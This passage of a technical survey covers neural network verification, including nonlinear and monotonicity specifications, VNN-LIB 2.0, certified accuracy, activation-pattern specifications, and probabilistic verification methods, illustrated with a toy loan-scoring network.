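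Merging lets a verifier encode a property but doesn't make the property easy to prove. The lender's requirement is true because, for every applicant, s − x1 − x2 equals −2·ReLU(x2 − 1), which is never positive. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it subtracts the range of x1 + x2 (0 to 4) from the range of s (−2 to 4) and gets −6 to 4, which includes positive values.

Alberti and colleagues tested how verifiers perform when their platform, CAISAR, automatically moves parts of a specification into the network. They used it to state the ten ACAS Xu properties in the original units, such as feet, with the scaling built into the network. The verifier PyRAT settled six of the ten properties in their usual form but only two of the new versions before time ran out. The Python version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported counterexamples to three properties that have none. When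 the team built in the composition of two networks, nnenum and PyRAT both failed to finish within an hour.

Roy and colleagues object to merging for different reasons. Once an engineer has combined two copies of a network into one file, the verifier has no record that they are identical, so it cannot reuse bounds from one for the other. The file it checks also differs from the one that will run in the product.

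### Properties with curves in them

Some requirements cannot be rewritten in linear form. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wanted to go beyond the requirement that a classifier's answer stay the same. They pointed out that a self-driving car can tolerate mistaking a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car.

A simple version of that idea is linear. If the true label is a vehicle, a counterexample is an input for which some animal class outscores all the vehicle classes, and this fits a VNN-LIB 1.0 query. Qin and colleagues wanted to weigh mistakes by how bad they are and how probable the network makes them. They gave each wrong label j a distance dⱼ from the true one and limited the expected distance to ε. A classifier turns its scores y into probabilities with exponentials, so multiplying out the denominator gives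 the condition

Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0

The method first computes a range for each score. Over that range, the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so a solver can replace the curve with the region between the two. This region contains every true value, along with some values the curve never takes. It is convex (it has no dents), and solvers handle convex problems efficiently. The method is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that holds.

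Qin and colleagues tried it on three tasks. For each task, they compared the share of test inputs for which they could prove the property with the share for which an attack found no counterexample. The true share of inputs that satisfy the property lies between the two.

| Task | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | Expected label distance at most 0.23 | Gap under 0.9 points for pixel changes up to 6/255 |
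| Adding two handwritten digits | Expected error in the sum at most 1 | Gap under 1.5 points at 2/255, about 13 points at 6/255 |
| Predicting a pendulum with friction | Predicted energy never rises | At radius 0.02, proved for 70.00% of test points, against 73.98% by exhaustive search |

The pendulum's state is only three numbers, so the team could compare their proofs with a brute-force search over 239,000 grid points. When they raised the radius to 0.06, the gap between the two methods grew to 22.05 points. A grid with as many points along each axis would need about 900 million points for a five-input network such as ACAS Xu.

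They also compared two pendulum models with similar test accuracy to see whether these proofs indicate anything useful about a model. At radius 0.06, they could prove the energy property for 64.16% of test points on one model and 34.53% on the other. Over 200 predicted steps, the first model's pendulum followed the simulated one much more closely and eventually came to rest, while the second model's kept swinging. This is a single pair of models on a toy problem, but it is direct evidence that a property taken from physics can reveal a fault that test accuracy misses.

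Their input regions were still norm balls around test inputs. They wanted to cover every reasonable input but could not define that set, even for handwritten digits, so they accepted a weaker claim that covered only inputs near the test inputs.

### Proving monotonicity or building it in

According to Boetius and Leue, people want monotonic networks in fields from medicine to aviation. Engineers can check a ReLU network for monotonicity without the two-copy search, because the network is made of linear pieces, each with a fixed slope. If no piece that an input can reach slopes downwards in savings, the network is monotonic in savings. The loan network's score rises by 1 for each unit of savings below 1 and falls by 1 for each unit above it, so checking the slopes finds the fault with only one copy.

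Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, penalised non-monotonic behaviour during training and increased the penalty until a solver could certify the network as monotonic. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, used counterexamples to monotonicity in training and also enforced monotonicity at prediction time.

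The lender can enforce it at that moment by giving each applicant the highest score that the network would give anyone with the same income and the same or lower savings. The loan network gives the applicant at (0, 2) a score of 0 and rejects them. With this change, they would get the score of the applicant at (0, 1), which is 1, and receive the loan. This guarantee requires the lender to solve a small optimisation problem for every application.

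A designer can also guarantee the property without a proof by allowing no negative weights. Raising an input then never lowers any later value in the network. The loan network breaks this rule because it has a weight of −2. The restriction is severe because the output of a ReLU network with no negative weights can only curve upwards. Each extra unit of savings would have to add at least as much to the score as the one before, so the network could not represent a benefit that levels off. The lender may therefore end up with a worse model.

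### Newer specification languages

VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need for much of this rebuilding. A query can declare several networks and say that one is an exact copy of another. Leaving out the version line, the monotonicity query for the loan network looks like this, with X and U as the two applicants and Y and V as their scores:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
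(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= U[1] 2.0)))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is the first applicant's income and X[1] is their savings. The two applicants have the same income, the second has at least as much in savings, and the last line makes the verifier search for a case in which the second scores lower.

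Because the file marks g as a copy of f, a verifier can reuse bounds from one for the other. A related declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The new version also allows nonlinear arithmetic, networks with several inputs or outputs, and conditions on values inside a network. The word "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the numbers as exact, even though rounding may make the result wrong. Roy and colleagues checked that the whole standard is consistent using Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

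Verifiers do not have to support all of this. For example, a tool can declare that it accepts only single-network queries. Every main-track benchmark in the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and tools went back to the 1.0 version when they met a construct they did not recognize. Roy and colleagues have also received proposals to add derivatives, which would let a user state monotonicity as a condition on slopes.

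The tools CAISAR and Vehicle work one level higher. Their users write a specification once, and the tool translates it into queries for a verifier. Both can refer directly to a data set, so a single definition of local robustness covers every image in it. CAISAR supports more verifiers, and its users can describe one network feeding another or require two networks to stay within a fixed distance of each other. When the CAISAR team tested this distance requirement on networks with five inputs, every verifier timed out.

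Vehicle connects verifiers to interactive proof tools. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, used it to prove that a simulated car stays on a straight road in a crosswind. The controller takes the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, and the proof about the car needs this fact about its output c:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Interval-based verifiers could not handle the condition in that form because it mixes inputs with the output, so Daggitt and colleagues used Marabou. Vehicle passed the result to Agda, where they completed the proof about the car. The network had over 20,000 units, compared with 10 or 20 in two earlier proofs of this kind, though they called a network of that size complete overkill for such an easy task.

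These languages are limited by the need to translate requirements into verifier queries. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query is still a check for whether one set of inputs satisfies every condition, so it cannot express the lender's requirement that, for every income, some level of savings is sufficient. CAISAR does not directly support such requirements either. Vehicle lets users write far richer statements than a verifier accepts, but proving them still requires turning them into queries that a verifier can answer. All three languages also need every term to be defined in numbers, so none of them helps with a word like "pedestrian" that nobody has defined that way.

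## What do certificates around test inputs say about new inputs?

A proof of local robustness covers one box around one input, usually a labelled image. People who use a classifier care about images that nobody has labelled yet. Researchers therefore measure what share of images in a random test set pass the check, and use it to estimate the share of new images that would pass.

### Certified accuracy

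The certified accuracy of a network is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Suppose labelled inputs (x, y) come from some source D. The quantity that certified accuracy estimates is

R = the probability, for a random (x, y) from D, that f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

R is a probability over images, and an image fails if its box contains even one counterexample. If the test images are an independent random sample from D, each passes with probability R, so ordinary sampling statistics apply.

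Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training method was designed to make proofs easier. The radius is 2/255, so each colour value can change by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

| Outcome | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
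| Correct, and proved locally robust | 6,604 | 66.04% |
| Correct, but the verifier ran out of time | 658 | 6.58% |
| Correct, but the box contains a counterexample | 1,092 | 10.92% |
| Misclassified | 1,646 | 16.46% |

The report gives the first two rows and the standard accuracy, 83.54%. The other two rows come from subtraction, assuming that the verifier never timed out on a misclassified image, since such an image is already a counterexample.

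For a share p measured on n images, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.6604 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.93 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 65.1% to 67.0%.

The timeouts widen the range of possible values for R. The robust share of this test set is 66.04% if none of the 658 unresolved images are robust and 72.62% if all of them are. Allowing for sampling error at both ends, R lies between about 65% and 73.5%. More test images would shrink only the sampling error. Reducing the uncertainty from timeouts would take a faster verifier or a longer time limit.

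This matters when people compare networks. A wider version of the same network has a standard accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and the verifier times out on 14.33% of the images. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the original network's. But the share of images it classifies correctly and robustly could be as high as 74.61%, so it may be the more robust network. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. It is still a valid lower bound if the verifier is sound.

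The estimate also applies to only one radius. A network of the same design, trained and checked at 8/255, has a standard accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

### When the estimate stops applying

The interval above assumes that the developers fixed the network before they looked at the test images. In certified training, they often don't. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes tuning a method's settings on the test set as seemingly common practice, and calls it "clearly problematic". The paper also tunes this way so that others can compare results, but it then repeats the CIFAR-10 tuning on a held-out fifth of the training images. Every resulting combination of standard and certified accuracy was worse. Some of that loss may come from training on fewer images, but a loss is also what one would expect if the original settings had been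 fitted to the test set. A network tuned on the test set is likely to do worse on new images than its published figure.

The share of problems that a tool solves in VNN-COMP is not an estimate of R either, because the people who propose benchmarks often select images by difficulty. For the vision transformers in the 2026 competition, they removed most images on which an attack succeeded, and also those that a basic method could easily verify. The benchmark built from the CIFAR-10 network above uses ten images. α,β-CROWN had timed out on three of them and taken over 100 seconds on three more. Selecting images this way makes it easier to compare verifiers, which is the purpose of the competition.

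Under distribution shift, new inputs come from a different source than the test set. Each proof stays true, since it concerns only its own box, but the share of test inputs that pass no longer carries over to the new ones. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, counting only the sign types that the data sets share. Certified accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so a certified accuracy above 81.50% on the German signs would not hold for the Chinese ones. An attacker who can choose the photograph, and not merely alter it, can cause a shift on purpose by picking one that fails.

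### A constant label can be wrong

An engineer could run the verifier on each new input as it arrives instead of relying on statistics from test inputs. But a proof of local robustness can succeed even when the network misclassifies the input, and a new input has no known label to check the prediction against.

For example, a verifier will certify the loan network's rejection of the applicant at (0, 2), because no score in the box of radius 0.2 around that applicant exceeds 0.4. The certificate is valid, but the lender would still want to fix the decision because it penalises the applicant for having more savings.

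How much a certificate raises the odds of a right answer depends on how many misclassified inputs also have a constant label throughout their boxes, a number that certified accuracy does not include. If all 1,646 images that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified had a constant label, 6,604 of 8,250 certified images, or 80%, would be classified correctly, which is lower than the network's overall accuracy of 83.54%. If none of them did, every certified image would be classified correctly. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and it would be easy to measure on a labelled test set.

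### Distances between images

Certifying inputs one at a time is also slow. An alternative is to prove robustness in a box around every training image in advance, then check whether a new image falls in one of those boxes. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) found that this fails completely on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

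They start with a test image of a 1 whose closest training image is 0.5294 away in the maximum norm. Within 0.2 of that training image, they found an altered version that the network classifies as an 8. Any box around the training image that a verifier can prove robust must therefore have a radius below 0.2, too small to reach the test image. This is typical, because for every digit, the smallest distance between any two images of that digit is well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. They report that 0% of test images lie in provable boxes around training images.

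*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports similar results for distances within the MNIST test set. The closest pair of images is 0.33 apart, and most images are much further from their nearest neighbour.

Much of this is due to the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. If one person's stroke is one pixel to the left of another's, the distance can be close to 1 even though the two digits look the same.

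Geng and colleagues call the usual approach "data as specification" and consider it overfitted, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of known examples. The criticism is fair if the goal is to reuse stored proofs for new inputs. It applies less to certified accuracy, which uses the share of test images with robust boxes to estimate how often new images will have robust boxes of their own. The new images don't need to lie in the old boxes.

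Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe the practice in those terms. A designer would like to verify every relevant box, but no formal description of the relevant ones exists, so the boxes around a test set are verified instead. They concede that this guarantees nothing for unseen boxes and defend it as a way to compare networks. Their tool, BaVerLy, saves time by checking several boxes together. The images are too far apart to merge their boxes at the input, so BaVerLy merges them at a layer inside the network, where images of the same class are closer together. It groups images by which units they switch on. On average, it ran 2.3 times faster than checking the boxes one by one.

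### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues built a new kind of specification from the same observation, that images far apart in pixels often switch the same ReLU units on and off. An activation pattern is a pair of lists of units (A, D), and an input follows the pattern if every unit in A is on and every unit in D is off. The remaining units can be in either state. On the loan network, the pattern "second unit off" describes every applicant with savings of at most 1, which is half of the input range.

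To find a pattern for a digit, they run all its training images through the network and choose a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1:

1. Put a unit in A if it is on for at least a share δ of the images.
2. Put a unit in D if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ.
3. Leave all other units out.

With δ = 1, the pattern contains only units that behave the same way for every training image. Lowering δ adds units, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the trade-off looks like this:

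| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

They then used the verifier Marabou to check whether every possible image that follows the pattern gets the class 1. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved this by ruling out all nine other digits. Their headline comparison of 84% with 0% comes from this result, since 959 of 1,135 is 84%. With δ = 1, the pattern is too loose, and Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits even inside a box of radius 0.2 around the training image from their example.

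They also checked whether one input could follow the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1 they could construct such an input for any pair of digits, but with δ = 0.99 they proved that none exists.

The 84% is for the digit 1 alone, the highest share of any digit. Adding up the reported counts for all ten digits at δ = 0.99 shows that about 78% of the test images follow the pattern for their own digit. The lowest share is 71%, for the digit 8.

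Running the network on an image shows which class it gets. These proofs also show that other inputs with the same pattern get the same class. But an input can lie at the edge of the pattern's region, with neighbours just outside it, so following a pattern doesn't guarantee local robustness. On the loan network, for example, an applicant with savings of exactly 1 follows the pattern "second unit off", but an applicant with savings of 1.01 doesn't.

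The pattern also comes from the network whose correctness is in question. A network that misclassified some 7s as 1s could show the pattern for 1 on those images, and Marabou would prove the same property. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. They blame the label and say that such images look like the wrong digit to people too. Oddly, their table lists no test image of another digit that follows the pattern at δ = 0.99.

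They also combined patterns with boxes. They took seven digit images from the 2021 competition whose boxes have known counterexamples, and tried to prove robustness only against inputs in the box that also follow the digit's pattern. At δ = 0.99 they proved this for all seven images at radius 0.05, and for six at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they checked a single wrong class per image, and at radius 0.12, about ten times the usual, they proved three of seven cases with δ = 0.9.

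The network still misclassifies the counterexamples in these boxes. The new specification excludes them because they don't follow the pattern, so a user is protected only by checking every input against the pattern and refusing those that break it. For the digit 1, that means refusing 176 of the 1,135 genuine test images.

### Patterns with fewer units

In follow-up work, the researchers looked for units they could drop from a pattern without losing the proof, since a pattern with fewer units covers a larger region. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an ACAS Xu network, in a head-on encounter where the advice is "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the "weak left" region. The pattern shared by those three points covered 10.61%, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and dropping units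 raised this to 32.43%. Three boxes are a weak baseline, because the network has so few inputs that an engineer could simply add more boxes.

The published version of the paper, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), has results for MNIST. The simplest method tries to drop one unit at a time and asks Marabou after each attempt whether the proof still holds. If it doesn't, the unit goes back in. A faster method drops random groups of units. The fastest guesses which units matter by looking at adversarial examples, and calls the verifier only at the end. For the digit 1:

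| Method | Units in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.11% |
| One unit at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.59% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.68% |
| Guess from adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.51% |

The original pattern covers 70.11% of test images in this experiment, compared with 84% in the 2023 paper. Boxes of radius 0.2, the largest in the 2024 competition, covered none. On a small network that classifies breast tumours, dropping units one at a time raised coverage for the two classes from about 81% and 80% to about 95% and 94%.

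High coverage, such as 98.59%, shows that a pattern describes the network's own decisions well, not that it defines the digit 1. The largest region in which every input gets the class 1 is the set of all inputs that the network classifies as 1. Those inputs get the class 1 by definition, so no verifier is needed to show it. As researchers drop more units, the pattern gets closer to that set. This is also true of the 2023 pattern that Geng and colleagues had already described as a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit.

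The evidence for patterns is stronger when they are used as a filter. VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, is too big to verify, so the researchers could only estimate its patterns. On average, a pattern covered 40% of the training images in its class, and the patterns rejected every adversarial example that two standard attacks produced from those images. But those attacks only try to change the class, and an attacker who knew about the filter would also try to keep the pattern.

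### Guarantees for every input

A global guarantee covers new inputs, whatever their source. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) obtain one by building a network that declines to answer near a decision boundary. They compute an upper limit on how fast the class scores can change anywhere in the input space. The network abstains whenever, under this limit, an input change of size ε could overturn the lead of its top class. Any answer it does give is therefore certified without running a verifier.

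In the loan network, changing each input by up to 0.2 moves the score by at most 0.4. The lender could therefore approve applicants who score at least 1.4, reject those who score below 0.6 and send the rest to the loan officer. For anyone approved or rejected this way, a change of that size could not make the original network give the opposite decision. If applicants are spread evenly over the input range, 36% of them go to the loan officer.

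The guarantee is less useful when the limit is loose. Multiplying the largest effects of the successive layers is a quick way to compute a limit, but on the loan network it gives 0.8 instead of 0.4. The lender must then approve only scores of at least 1.8 and reject only scores below 0.2, which sends 64% of applicants to the loan officer. Leino and colleagues address this by making abstention part of training, so that the network learns to keep its scores well apart and its limit low. A network that always abstains would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee means little without the share of inputs that get a correct answer, which is again estimated from a test set.

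Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, check an existing network. Their property requires robustness only where the network is confident:

for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) and f(x′) have the same class

Here conf is the probability that the network assigns to its top class and κ is a threshold. With the proof, a user can run the network on a new input and tell from its confidence whether the proof guarantees that the answer is locally robust. The proof uses the two-copy encoding in Marabou, with a sound linear approximation of the formula for probabilities. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead search for the smallest lead over the other classes that guarantees robustness at any input.

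A network can be confidently and robustly wrong. Checking global robustness also takes a lot of computation, partly because the proof has to hold for every array of numbers the network accepts, including images that no camera would produce. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, global robustness verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

Verifying every allowed input is already practical for controllers with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must prove two safety conditions for every state within the allowed bounds, so no estimate is needed for new states within them.

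### When the right answer changes inside the box

All of this relies on Huang and colleagues' assumption that the true label stays the same throughout the box. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that the assumption fails at radii researchers had used for MNIST.

In one study, researchers altered images of handwritten digits by up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked people to label them. A change of that size can fade a stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. People labelled some of the altered images as a different digit. Some of the networks under attack had certificates for changes of that size, so they provably kept the original class, which was wrong for these images.

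A network that followed human judgement would fail the robustness check in such a box. A network that passes must misclassify some inputs in the box, yet certified accuracy counts the image as a success. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against ordinary adversarial examples makes this failure worse, since it teaches the network to ignore changes that matter. At a radius of 0.5, every box contains the uniformly grey image, so no classifier can label two images from different classes correctly and be robust around both.

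This limits what larger boxes could achieve. To contain even the closest other image in the MNIST test set, a box needs a radius of 0.33, which is in the range where people start to see different digits. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the objection hardly applies, because changing each pixel by at most two brightness steps out of 255 won't turn a cat into a dog. But a box that small is also very unlikely to contain another, independently taken photograph.

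## Can a specification allow for rare failures?

A single counterexample is enough to refute any of the properties described so far. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu set, for example, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, and a yes-or-no verdict cannot distinguish a network that breaks it often from one that breaks it almost never. A quantitative specification instead limits how often a property may fail. It adds a probability distribution D over the inputs and a tolerance δ to the usual input and output conditions:

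Pr(f(x) violates Q) ≤ δ, when x is drawn at random from D

Suppose the lender wants the loan network to reject at most 20% of applicants, and each rejection, meaning a score below 1, counts as a violation. If income and savings are both spread evenly between 0 and 2, the rejected applicants fill two triangles, one where income and savings add up to less than 1 and one where savings exceed income by more than 1. Each triangle has an area of 0.5 and the whole square has an area of 4, so the network rejects 25% of applicants and fails the specification. If incomes are spread evenly between 1 and 2 instead, no applicant falls inside either triangle, and the network rejects 0%. The result for the same network therefore depends on the distribution of applicants, which somebody has to choose or, in some work, fit to data with a second model.

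Some requirements only make sense as probabilities. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the example of demographic parity, a fairness condition that compares approval rates between groups:

Pr(approved | disadvantaged) / Pr(approved | advantaged) ≥ γ

A common choice for γ is 0.8. Suppose savings are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in both groups, but incomes run from 1 to 2 in the advantaged group and from 0 to 2 in the other. The loan network approves 100% of the first group and 75% of the second, so it fails at γ = 0.8. No individual applicant is a counterexample, and the network passes dependency fairness because group membership is not one of its inputs.

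### Splitting the input region

Boetius and colleagues compute bounds on a probability with a program called PV. It works much like an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier:

1. Compute a range for the network's output over each box of inputs.
2. If the whole box satisfies the property, add its probability to one total. If the whole box violates the property, add its probability to another.
3. Split the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable, and repeat.

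The violating total is a lower bound on the probability of violation, and 1 minus the satisfying total is an upper bound. The table below applies the process to the loan network, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, using interval arithmetic for step 1. Each row cuts the input region into squares half as wide as those in the row above.

| Squares | All approved | All rejected | Undecided | Bounds on the rejection probability |
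|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 75% |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6.25% to 50% |
| 64 | 40 | 9 | 15 | 14.1% to 37.5% |

(Some of the rejected squares have a corner that scores exactly 1, but a single point has probability zero.) PV can stop as soon as the bounds show whether the rejection rate is within the tolerance. If the lender tolerated 40% rejections, the bounds in the last row would prove that the network meets the specification. If the tolerance were 20%, PV would have to keep splitting until the lower bound rose above 20%.

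Boetius and colleagues ran this calculation for Property 2 on several ACAS Xu networks, with inputs spread evenly over the property's box. The exact rates in this table come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, which ran on faster hardware.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
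| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Network 5,8 violates the property about 15 times as often as network 4,9, a difference that an ordinary verifier would not reveal. But real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over the box, so these percentages are not failure rates in flight. The bounds also ignore rounding errors.

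Converse and colleagues published an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, in 2020. It divides the input space into flat-sided regions that need not be boxes. They used it to find how often small changes to an ACAS Xu input would produce each of the five pieces of advice, and reported an average of 33 minutes per problem. PV took 21 seconds on weaker hardware, although Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own reference inputs because the ACAS Xu training data is not public.

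Splitting gets harder with every extra input. On a benchmark built from US census data, PV checked demographic parity for networks with up to seven inputs in less than half an hour each, but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. These networks had ten hidden units. By comparison, a small digit image has 784 inputs. Work continues on carrying whole distributions through a network, and *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) introduces two new ways to approximate them.

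### Counting violations

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so any input region contains a finite number of representable inputs, and a program can in principle count those that violate a property. If the loan network's inputs are rounded to two decimals, 10,100 of the 40,401 possible applicants score below 1, or just under 25%.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use an ordinary verifier to compute the violation rate, the share of inputs that violate a property. For each box of inputs, the program checks whether some inputs violate the property and whether some satisfy it. If the box contains both kinds, the program cuts it in half and checks each half. Otherwise it counts the whole box as violating or satisfying.

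They also proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of the logic puzzles described earlier. In the puzzle network, each solution corresponds to exactly one input that makes every output equal to 1, so counting those inputs counts the solutions. Counting a puzzle's solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy.

Their exact method took 3 to 4 hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs. They therefore wrote a randomised version, CountingProVe:

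1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip, and repeat until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly.
3. Double the count once for each coin flip.

After s flips, each violating input has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of still being in the box, so the scaled-up count is right on average even if the cuts are badly balanced. A single run can be far too high, so the program reduces each estimate by about 1.4%, repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the smallest result. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate, with at most a 1 in 128 chance of being above the true rate. Applying the same procedure to the satisfying inputs gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues give.

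For Property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2,7, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours, while the exact method had found no answer after 24 hours.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, count the inputs that violate a property in binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Such a network can be translated into a logical formula, and existing programs can approximately count the formula's solutions. Their tool, NPAQ, solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with up to 51,410 weights and constants. It counts all inputs equally, which implicitly assumes a uniform distribution.

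One experiment used the counting tool NPAQ to estimate how many ways of flipping up to five pixels in a 10 × 10 black-and-white digit would change a network's answer. The most accurate network, at 88%, had the most such inputs. In another experiment, networks trained against adversarial examples had more adversarial inputs than the original networks in 11 of 16 comparisons. This second result is weaker than it looks, because NPAQ's default settings only guarantee a count within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with 80% confidence. The experiment also allowed at most two flipped pixels, which gives just 5,051 possible images per digit, so a computer could run such a small network on all of them and get the exact count. NPAQ is more useful for the fairness queries, where there are 2⁶⁶ possible inputs.

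### Estimating a rate from samples

Sampling needs no knowledge of a network's weights. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of drawing n independent inputs without a single violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claiming with 99.9% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples without a failure, because that is when this chance falls to 0.001 for p equal to one in a million. If one sample fails, the same claim takes about 9.2 million samples in total. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network. It is inversely proportional to the limit claimed for p, so a limit of one in a billion takes 6.9 billion samples without a failure, but raising the confidence to 99.9999% only doubles the number.

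Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method called multi-level splitting to estimate much smaller rates. Suppose the lender wants to know how often a score falls below 0.001. With inputs spread evenly, the true answer is one in 4 million, so a million random applicants would probably include none. The method gets there in stages:

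1. Draw 10,000 applicants and keep the 10% with the lowest scores, which are all below about 0.63.
2. Copy them to get back to 10,000 and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its score above 0.63.
3. Keep the lowest 10% again. Their scores are now below about 0.2, which has a probability of 1 in 100.
4. Continue until the cutoff would drop below 0.001, then count the share of applicants below 0.001.

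On the loan network, this takes six rounds of keeping 10%, after which about 25% of the remaining applicants score below 0.001. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.1⁶ × 0.25, or one in 4 million. An event ten times rarer needs only one more round. But each round takes a lot of computation, because Webb and colleagues moved each copy up to 2,000 times per round.

"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" tests multi-level splitting, a sampling method for estimating the probability of rare events, on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that 172 of these properties have counterexamples. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found none for the 8 properties with the rarest violations. Multi-level splitting typically took 3 seconds, compared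 with 3 minutes for plain sampling, and it also ran on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. When it finds no violation, it supports only an estimate that the violation rate is below a chosen threshold.

Often the question is only whether the failure rate exceeds a fixed limit, and answering it can take far fewer samples than measuring the rate. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider a limit of 10%, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. Estimating the rate directly would take over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a typical large image classifier. Their tool, PROVERO, first tests easier claims, such as whether the rate is above 25%. If the true rate is 30%, 4,246 samples can be enough. When the true rate is very close to the limit, PROVERO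 needs about as many samples as direct estimation. They ran it on photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, which are far too large for exact verifiers.

### Proving a worst-case claim with random noise

Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but the claim it supports covers every input in a ball. It replaces a classifier f with a new one that runs f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and f gives the top class to a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same class to every input within a straight-line distance of

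r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Moving the input moves all its noisy copies with it, and the formula covers the worst case, in which they leave the region of the top class as fast as possible.

For the loan applicant at (1, 0.5) and noise with σ = 0.2, the original network approves about 96.1% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.961) is about 1.77, so r is about 0.2 × 1.77, or 0.35. The smoothed network therefore approves every applicant within 0.35 of this one. The formula is exact here, because the smoothed network rejects applicants below the line x1 + x2 = 1, which is 0.35 away.

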